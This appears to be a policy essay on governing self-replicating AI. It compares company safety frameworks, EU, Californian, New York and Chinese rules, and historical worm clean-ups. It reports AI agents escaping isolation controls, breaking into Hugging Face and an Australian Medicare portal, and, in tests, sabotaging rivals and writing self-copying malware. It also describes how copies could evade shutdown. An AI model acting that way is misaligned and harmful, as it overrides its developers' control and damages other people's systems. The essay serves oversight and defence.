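Under Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a model would move up to AI Safety Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or was capable of "autonomous replication in the lab". Anthropic defined the second criterion as a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. The tasks tested the basic abilities an AI system would need to gather resources and survive in the real world if nobody tried to stop it. Anthropic developed them with ARC Evals, which specialised in such tests and is now called METR.

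On paper, Anthropic promised to have stronger protection for a model's weights in place before training a model that could pass this threshold, and to pause training if the protection was not ready. It also counted abilities that a model could gain through further training costing less than 1% of the original amount. This was sensible because a thief or a customer might add such training later.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted a threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that replication at the level it first had in mind did not require level 3 safeguards.

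Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It mentioned autonomous replication only in brackets, as an example of another ability that may deserve similar attention. A model that reached the checkpoint would probably have many of the skills needed to copy itself, but nobody had to check whether it could.

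Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect in July. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that automates research. None of them mentions replication, and the company's change log shows no attempt to restore it in the four revisions since February.

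When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it gave reasons that apply to thresholds in general. It had found preset ability levels much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models now passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also argued that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and that if a careful developer paused, careless ones might set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

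None of this explains why replication should have no threshold. The 2024 explanation comes closer, but it supports setting a higher threshold. Even if a model that passes half of some simple tasks doesn't need stronger safeguards, a model that can keep a growing population of copies running against active defenders very probably does, and Anthropic could have set the threshold there.

Dropping the threshold may have made little difference to the safeguards in place. Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections in May 2025 because of the risk from weapons, so models since then have had the security that the replication threshold would have required. However, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, points out that the 2023 policy was about "containment", which included stopping a model from taking its own weights out, while the 2024 version dealt only with security. The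 difference matters most for a model that works inside the company every day.

Anthropic's current policy partly addresses self-copying under the heading of misaligned AI. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit sabotage that substantially raises the risk of a later global catastrophe. The evidence might include limits on a model's access, internal monitoring and tests for deception. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems. Such a search could well reveal a model's attempt to copy itself out of the company. But an agent that spread among household devices and did only moderate damage would not meet the policy's description of sabotage.

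Opinion on the rewrite was mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It welcomes the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and expected some people to be upset. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

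Karnofsky is right about the text, but what it says is also the best reason not to rely on such policies. Anthropic promises to publish each change to its policy by the time the change takes effect, but it can make changes without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from December 2023, treated replication as part of "model autonomy". A model that could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human direction would have reached the highest risk level, and OpenAI said it would stop developing any model that reached that level.

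OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category up. AI self-improvement remained a "tracked" category, which means OpenAI tests for it before each major release and prepares safeguards. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" became a research category, for which OpenAI promises to study how harm might come about, develop better tests and, where feasible, share summaries of its findings. If AI systems get better at replicating, OpenAI plans to make replication a tracked category, which might then require safeguards.

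OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it did not track self-replication because its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not mature enough. Measurement was less of an obstacle, since *RepliBench* came out the same year.

The definition is also narrow. To meet it, a model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without using abilities from the other tracked categories. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that spreads by breaking into computers therefore belongs under cybersecurity. A model reaches the first cybersecurity threshold if it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or find and exploit flaws that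 matter in practice. A worm that spread through television boxes with no passwords might meet neither condition.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers defending only against moves one can describe in detail a doomed approach, especially for autonomous replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favorable, saying the research categories seem good. I find Mowshowitz more persuasive here because the early stages of replication look much the same whatever harm follows, so a company can test for them without knowing what that harm would be.

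The framework's cybersecurity category has since provided some oversight. During a security test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Around the same time, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. The framework says OpenAI will halt development of models at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

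OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the level, and set out safeguards for its release. OpenAI accepted a substantial delay under a voluntary policy, but it decided for itself what the evidence showed, how much to stop and when to resume. It also acted because Astra could break into computers. If Astra had been equally good at copying itself but worse at hacking, the framework would have required only more research.

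Google DeepMind followed a similar path. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. This clearly defined one kind of self-copying AI but left out copying onto hijacked machines. The second version, from February 2025, dropped this threshold. Version 3.0, from September 2025, has no separate heading for replication, but it addresses part of the danger by covering models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

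Meta's first framework, by contrast, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published such policies. Each policy covers the developer's own models, so even a very strict one would not affect what someone does with another company's weights.

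"Loss of control" is broader than replication in most ways, since it includes a model that refuses to shut down but never copies itself. But the term fits poorly when a person wants the copies to spread, because the agent is then following instructions. Companies treat that case as misuse, usually under cybersecurity.

### The European Union

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists risks that very capable general-purpose models might pose, including making copies of themselves or training other models. A recital explains the purpose of a law and can guide a court in reading it, but it does not impose a duty.

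Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer whose model poses "systemic risk" to test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models that have a comparable impact. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

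A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Companies that sign it must assess four risks for each such model, including loss of control. The code lists self-replication as a possible source of this risk, alongside deception and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Signatories must test for the risk, set levels they consider acceptable, and hold back or withdraw a model that exceeds them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show the Commission that they meet Article 55 in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

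This is the strongest binding rule that covers self-copying AI, but it lets the company choose the tests and set the acceptable level of risk, subject to the Commission's review. One developer might test every step of replication, from obtaining weights to surviving a clean-up, while another might argue from a general test of autonomy that its model is far from dangerous.

Companies have begun to base their policies on these legal definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to the European code's wording. Following California's law, it adds evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

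### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user, but it does not mention replication separately.

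Developers must also publish a report before releasing a powerful new model and send the state their summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, stressed that companies could face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't give the state the power to stop a model.

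SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises closer to legal duties, but the company mostly writes those promises itself. Skipping a replication test could be a violation if the company's framework includes one, but California can't require that test if the framework covers loss of control by other means. Anthropic keeps its compliance document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the document as the first such plan from a major AI company, and Anthropic says it covers sabotage and loss of control.

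New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It is similar to California's law, and Anthropic cites both as examples of governments starting to require published safety frameworks. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

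### What a company would have to report

Suppose a model copies its weights from a company's servers to a rented machine, runs there for a week and makes two more copies. Staff then find and delete all three, and nobody is hurt.

In California, a company whose model copied itself might not have to report it. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* lists loss of control and leaked weights among the incidents developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases, but the law counts loss of control or the removal of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company would also have to report the copies if the model had deceived it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that simply used a password someone had left unsecured might not meet these conditions.

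The European code is stricter. It treats a model's removal of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company must report to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been injured. This is a much better rule for replicators, because a report is most useful while the system is still harmless and has made few copies.

Both rules would work less well if the agent had copied only its instructions and memory and kept using the company's hosted model. Because no weights would have moved, the company would have to recognise the event as a loss of control, and it might mistake the three copies for new paying customers.

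### China

TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards body, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. It describes a future risk that AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from people. MIRI, a US non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes TC260 as writing that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" towards improving itself. Chinese officials therefore take the subject seriously, but the framework is guidance and doesn't set a replication test that developers have to pass.

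China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They govern services offered to the public and deal largely with content, and they exempt institutions that develop such systems without offering them to the public. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, which uses green, yellow and red zones, is more specific about replication, but it binds other developers only if they adopt it.

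### Whom the rules leave out

The table compares the rules by what they demand and whom they reach.

| Rule | Main demands | Who enforces it | Open-weight models | University researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Tests, safeguards and incident reports; possible withdrawal of a model | European Commission | Yes, if large enough | Research-only models exempt |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework and incident reports | State attorney general | Yes, if large enough | Only if they train a model that large |
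| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A published framework and incident reports | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | Yes, if large enough | Unlikely to reach a typical experiment |
| China's governance framework | Voluntary precautions | Nobody | As guidance | As guidance |
| Company policies | Tests, safeguards and sometimes a pause | The company | Only the company's own | No |

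The European and Californian computing thresholds exclude the models that matter most for copying. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Training a model with 27 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens would therefore take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is half the European threshold and a twentieth of California's. A model of that size copied itself across four machines in Palisade's experiment, and Anthropic's researchers were worried about even smaller ones. The Commission could designate such a model individually, but it would need to single it out from a great many others.

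Model size is still a reasonable guide to some dangers. The largest models are usually the most capable, and only a few companies can afford to train them, so regulators know whom to ask. For self-copying AI, a law that covers only the largest models is most useful for preventing a leading company's model from escaping and least useful against a mediocre model that can already run almost anywhere.

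Even when a law covers an open-weight model, it mainly regulates the developer's decision to release it. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model, but that won't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore much more useful for open-weight models than a power of recall.

University researchers are mostly outside these laws because they use models that somebody else trained. The AI Act also exempts models and systems developed solely for scientific research. Neither the Toronto team nor Palisade would have needed an AI regulator's permission for its experiment. Computer crime law would have applied only after a copy had escaped to a stranger's machine.

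### Proposals from the companies in 2026

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposes US federal rules. Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and hire an independent evaluator to publish a review. The proposal would close the gap in California's reporting rule by requiring a report within 15 days whenever a model's weights left without authorisation, even if no one was hurt.

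Anthropic's proposal also gives options for how a government agency could stop a company. If an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency might fine the developer or forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggests safeguards against abuse, such as making the agency go to court first. These measures go further than what Anthropic now commits to in its own policy, which is consistent with its argument that one company can't pause alone. Anthropic isn't a neutral adviser, because the rules would also bind its competitors.

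The proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on ability might make sense later. For replication, it arguably makes sense now, since the models that copy themselves in tests already fall below the proposed threshold.

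OpenAI would spread the duties more widely. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asks governments to require security measures of developers, of the services that host and run models, of the businesses that build on them, and of users. Including the hosts is useful because they can see open-weight models running on their machines long after the developer has lost track of them. But the proposal mainly addresses cyberattacks, and a duty to secure one's systems doesn't include looking for agents that copy themselves. On 30 November, OpenAI followed with *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared safety standards across the industry.

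Outside the companies, *Law at the Speed of AI* is still the legal proposal that regulates copying most directly. It would create a compulsory register of copies, which, unlike the thresholds based on computing power, would apply equally to large and small models. Its weakness is that the agents that most need to be registered are the least likely to register.

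## Who could stop copies that had escaped?

No institution has the legal power to delete escaped copies of an AI system from every machine they might reach. Police and companies have stopped some malicious programs by taking over something that all the copies relied on, such as a server or a web address, but many machines often stayed infected for years. An agent that relies on a company's hosted model has a similar weak point, but copies that carry open weights don't, so people would have to clear them machine by machine and country by country.

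### Emergency teams and fast worms

After the Morris worm, the US Defense Department funded an emergency response team called CERT. It collected reports of attacks, worked with software makers on fixes and told administrators what to do. Governments and large companies have since set up hundreds of similar teams, many of which cooperate through an international forum, FIRST.

Most of these teams can give advice but not orders. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, can order other civilian federal agencies to repair or disconnect their systems, but it can't order private owners to do so. Since 2021 it has been able to make internet providers identify the owners of vulnerable systems in critical infrastructure. Congress excluded household devices from that power, so CISA couldn't use it to trace the owners of infected television boxes.

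Advice helps only if people have time to act on it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003, at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code Red, a 2001 worm, took 37 minutes to double, according to IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet*. Slammer infected about 75,000 machines. At its initial rate, it would have reached that number from a single copy in less than two and a half minutes, but the copies slowed one another down by clogging the network.

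*Inside the Slammer Worm*, a later article by the same researchers, concluded that Slammer spread too quickly for any human response to be effective. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, and the machines that escaped infection were mostly those that already had it or were behind firewalls that blocked the worm's traffic. Network operators could later filter out that traffic, which was easy to recognise. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but an unpatched machine could be infected again.

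### How fast defenders would have to work

AI models that carry their own weights would spread much more slowly. Anthropic estimates a doubling time of days. As an illustration, if the number of copies doubled every three days and nobody noticed for ten days, the number would grow about tenfold (2^(10/3)).

At that rate the number of copies grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, each day. To hold it level, defenders must remove each day's growth, which is about 21% of the copies present at the end of the day. Defenders who start when there are 100 copies must find about 26 a day. If they start ten days later, when there are about 1,000, they must find about 260 a day.

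Removing slightly less than 21% of copies a day would still slow their spread. At 15% a day, the doubling time would rise from three days to about ten, which gives other measures time to work. But even removing 30% a day would take more than ten weeks to reduce 10,000 copies to one. These figures assume that new copies keep finding machines to run on and that defenders can find the last hundred copies as easily as the first thousand. The Toronto team's clean-up suggests the second assumption is optimistic.

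### Cutting off Conficker

Even an ordinary clean-up can be slow, as it was with the Conficker worm, which appeared in late 2008. Conficker spread through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had already released a patch. Infected machines checked for instructions at a list of web addresses that changed every day. They accepted only those signed with the author's private cryptographic key, so an outsider who registered one of the addresses could log the machines that contacted it but could not command them.

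Microsoft, security companies and organisations that run the internet's naming system formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block those addresses before the worm's author could use them. The group had no authority over the infected machines, but it had the cooperation of the registries, which control who gets a web address. A review by ICANN (2010), the non-profit that coordinates internet names, describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

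A later version of the worm used addresses under 103 national domains, such as India's .in and France's .fr. According to SecurityWeek, these domains' registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN, and local laws sometimes made blocking difficult. So the group had to persuade registries country by country.

That worked surprisingly well. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for a review of the effort, the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the main success was keeping the author from gaining control of the infected machines, and the biggest failure was not cleaning them. The Register's *Conficker's 6m strong botnet confounds security probes* (2010) reported that the number of infected machines was still holding steady at about six million in August 2010. Conficker had turned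 off security updates on those machines, which made Microsoft's removal tool ineffective. Some companies cleaned their computers and then reinfected them from old backups.

Elektor's *Abandoned Zombies Haunt the Net* describes a study by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten that found nearly a million machines still infected with Conficker six years after the containment effort began. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. If the two counts are roughly comparable, the number of infected machines fell by about 0.1% a day, compared with 21% in the example above. Conficker's remaining copies did little harm without instructions, so owners had little reason to remove them quickly. An AI agent that can choose its own next step would not become idle just because its author had lost contact.

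### WannaCry's accidental off switch

WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that it tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address for about $10, hoping to track the infections. Each new copy turned out to check the address and stop if it got an answer, so registering it largely halted the outbreak.

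Hutchins needed no permission, because anyone may buy an unused web address. But the switch didn't unlock files or remove the worm, and it didn't protect machines that couldn't reach the address. Versions without the check appeared within days. In December 2018, Kryptos Logic, the security company that employed him, was still seeing contacts from more than 630,000 IP addresses in a week, though this isn't a count of machines. Somebody therefore has to keep the web address working indefinitely.

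People planning a response can't assume that a program's author built in a kill switch. Even if an AI agent had one, a copy that could read its own code might remove it, as copies of the Toronto worm removed a faulty start-up check.

### Deleting code from private machines

Police have sometimes used malicious programs' own control systems to delete them from private machines. In 2019 French police, working with the security company Avast, took over the server that controlled a worm called Retadup and used it to remove the worm from more than 850,000 computers. Another program, Emotet, spread mainly by email and let criminals install other programs. It had infected about 1.6 million computers in the ten months before police from eight countries took over its servers in January 2021. The police had authority over the servers in their own territory. German federal police used the captured system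 to send infected machines a replacement for Emotet that deleted itself on 25 April. Sending one command to all infected machines can be far faster than cleaning them one at a time, but it can't reach a computer that is switched off. It is unclear how many machines stayed infected, and criminals had rebuilt the Emotet network by November 2021.

The same year, intruders broke into Microsoft Exchange mail servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Owners removed thousands of the shells, but hundreds remained. In April a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to delete one group's remaining shells from American servers without asking the owners first. The FBI did not repair the underlying flaw or look for other malicious programs, so a cleaned server could still be vulnerable. A 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure had made such operations easier by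 letting one judge issue a warrant covering damaged computers in five or more federal districts.

The most recent of these operations targeted PlugX, a program that hackers backed by the Chinese government used to control computers and steal information. French police and the French security company Sekoia led the international operation. Sekoia had found that one version of PlugX would delete itself on command. The FBI tested the command to make sure it left other files and functions alone, and used it to delete PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The US Department of Justice obtained the first of nine warrants for this in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025.

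Internet providers told American owners about the deletion afterwards. The Record reports that the court had allowed the department to keep the operation secret until January. That secrecy was reasonable while the hackers might still interfere, but it meant that the FBI changed thousands of people's computers months before the public knew.

PlugX had turned up in more than 170 countries, according to Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware*, but the American warrants covered only computers in the United States. Sekoia had offered to let each government decide whether to delete the program from machines in its own territory, since a private company that alters other people's computers may be breaking the law. The deletion command also couldn't clean USB sticks that weren't plugged in, a serious gap because this version of PlugX spread through them.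 There is no good count of the copies left worldwide.

According to Courthouse News, Sekoia discovered the control server in September 2023, sixteen months before the American operation ended. That delay was tolerable for an infection that was already several years old, but it would be far too long for copies that doubled every three days.

### Who has to report an escape

Biosafety and cybersecurity rules require prompt reporting so that people can act sooner. An American laboratory that loses or accidentally releases one of the most dangerous listed pathogens must tell federal regulators immediately and send a written report within seven days. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency.

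EU cybersecurity law requires organisations in important sectors to give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Australia gives operators of critical infrastructure 12 hours to report the most serious incidents. These duties mostly fall on the organisation under attack, so they work only if it notices the attack.

When an AI agent escapes, its developer may be the only one who knows. The European code requires developers to report within five days and California within fifteen, but neither requires them to tell the owner of a machine the agent has entered, a gap that mattered in Australia in 2026.

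On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. It retrieved public and non-public data and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or established lasting access.

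OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there found the message in a routine check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

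OpenAI had waited because it wanted to investigate and give a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). It later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting for a full account is a bad rule for anything that can copy itself. If the agent had been doubling every three days, the copies would have multiplied about 800 times in the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. Before that, OpenAI had failed to notice the incident for 54 days. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that period, because deadlines normally start when somebody discovers the incident.

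Better monitoring might have stopped the Australian government website hack. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and called staff for an urgent review, and that it has cut off live internet access in these research environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company also promised money for a local response task force. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further breach on 2 October.

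### Whether any copies have escaped so far

No AI incident made public by early December 2026 is known to have involved self-copying outside a test. The Medicare agent entered a server and took data, but there is no sign that it set up a running copy there. There is also no sign that the agents that left the UK institute's test networks in July, or those that broke into Hugging Face, set up running copies.

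The closest cases come from controlled experiments. *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026) describes tests in which Claude agents sabotaged rival agents and escalated to self-replicating malicious software. A worm written by an agent may contain no AI model, so it isn't necessarily a copy of the agent. But people would have to stop it in the same way, and whoever ran the agent might not know that it had released anything.

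The clean record is only moderately reassuring. OpenAI and Anthropic each found incidents in old logs weeks or months after they happened. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may keep no logs and has no company reviewing them. People would probably have noticed a large outbreak by now, but they might have missed a small one that died out.

### Switching off hosted models

If a copy depends on a hosted model, the model's developer can cut it off, much as police could cut off Emotet once they held its servers. The developer needs no warrant, because it can close the copies' accounts under its own terms of service. Cloud companies can also suspend servers that copies have rented. If either refuses, a court may be able to order it to act. Microsoft has used civil lawsuits since 2010 to cut criminal networks off from their web addresses.

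The main difficulty is identifying the copies' queries, which arrive under the names of genuine customers if each copy has a stolen access key. The developer could switch the whole model off, but that would also cut off every hospital, bank and business using it, so staff would probably hesitate if they knew of only a few hundred copies. Closing accounts one at a time is less disruptive but is subject to the 21% calculation. A developer would do well to decide in advance who may order a full shutdown and how much evidence that person needs.

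Copies can also move to another company's model. Several companies would then have to act within a short time, using the same description of what to look for. The Conficker group shows that competitors can cooperate like this without being legally required to, but the group took months to organise, and its members did not have to turn away paying customers.

### Removing open-weight copies across borders

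No company can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could either carry its weights or download them again from a public website. If it downloads them, the website's operator could block the file, which might slow the worm considerably. This would not work against a worm that carries its weights.

Police would then have to remove copies from individual machines, and a warrant like the one used against PlugX would be poorly suited to this. The FBI could use a deletion command built into PlugX, but an AI agent might have no such command or might ignore it. Investigators could try to enter each machine through the flaw the agent had used, but the agent might have fixed that flaw. Identifying what to delete is also harder, because nobody has an innocent reason to keep PlugX, while a person may legitimately have the same open-weight model on the same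 computer. A careful warrant would have to target the agent's instructions and running program, not every file that contains the weights.

A judge's warrant also has no force in other countries. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets police in one member country read data stored in another without that country's permission only if the data are public or a person entitled to disclose them agrees. It gives police no general power to delete anything. Members must keep a contact point open at all hours, which speeds up urgent requests. China and Russia have not joined. The German police reached machines abroad by sending the Emotet replacement from a server they controlled, but this method would not reach self-contained copies, which would not contact any server.

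Internet providers may be able to act sooner than the police, because many customer contracts let them disconnect an infected device. Disconnection prevents a copy from spreading without changing anything on the owner's machine, so the owner still has to clean or replace the device before reconnecting it. Governments could require providers to disconnect infected devices, but they would have to deal with devices wrongly identified as infected and with people who rely on the connection for medical alarms or work.

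### Plans for a loss-of-control emergency

Several research groups have published plans for responding to AI systems that escape human control, but most concern much worse events than a worm on television boxes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU code's definition of loss of control, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is broader. An outbreak of a few thousand copies that are hard to remove could easily meet that definition and still fall outside Gruetzemacher's plan.

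Gruetzemacher's plan separates accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against people. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. For a deliberate adversary, it recommends escalating steps that officials authorise one by one. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. More severe steps shut down parts of networks and deny the AI computing power. The most extreme would cut off electricity, causing catastrophic damage in order to prevent something worse.

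Self-copying AI doesn't fit neatly into this division. If a maintenance agent makes unwanted copies because of a bad instruction, that is an accident, but the agent may also restart copies that people stop, which looks like resistance. An automatic limit on new copies would be useful in either case, and Gruetzemacher argues that circuit breakers can be introduced now with little political difficulty. That is probably right for a company's own network, but a breaker that disconnected other people's machines would need a legal basis that most countries do not yet provide.

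The plan also distinguishes stopping the spread from eliminating the threat, and warns that copies may lie dormant until the restrictions end. Conficker and the Toronto clean-up support that warning. A government that reconnected a network after a week with no sign of copies might have to start again, so it would need to keep looking for them even after they seemed to be gone.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the plan and argues that the response should still function when they work poorly. But in the timing example, every three days of delay would double the work, which suggests that this would not hold for replicators. Gruetzemacher also leaves out geopolitics, while acknowledging that a global response would require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. These omissions keep the framework manageable, but the plan doesn't establish who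 would make the decision or whose machines that person could act on.

Other plans focus on preparation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, grades incidents by severity and persistence, and emphasises limiting in advance where an AI system works, what tools it has and what it may do. Persistence is a good measure for replicators because a mild outbreak that nobody can end may deserve more attention than a worse one that stops by itself. Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND deal mainly with the institutions and legal arrangements that governments need beforehand. Their colleague Vermeer examined last resorts, including a global internet shutdown, specialised AI to fight the escaped system, and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere.

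Those last resorts would do far more damage than most worms have, so no sensible government would use them against slow copies on household devices. A government could order few measures quickly that are less drastic than these but reach further than a warrant for a few thousand computers. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers, who advise making devices harder to infect while preparing for "a world where they are here to stay". Judging by Conficker, this is realistic, although a permanent population of AI agents would need continual attention, unlike Conficker's idle copies.
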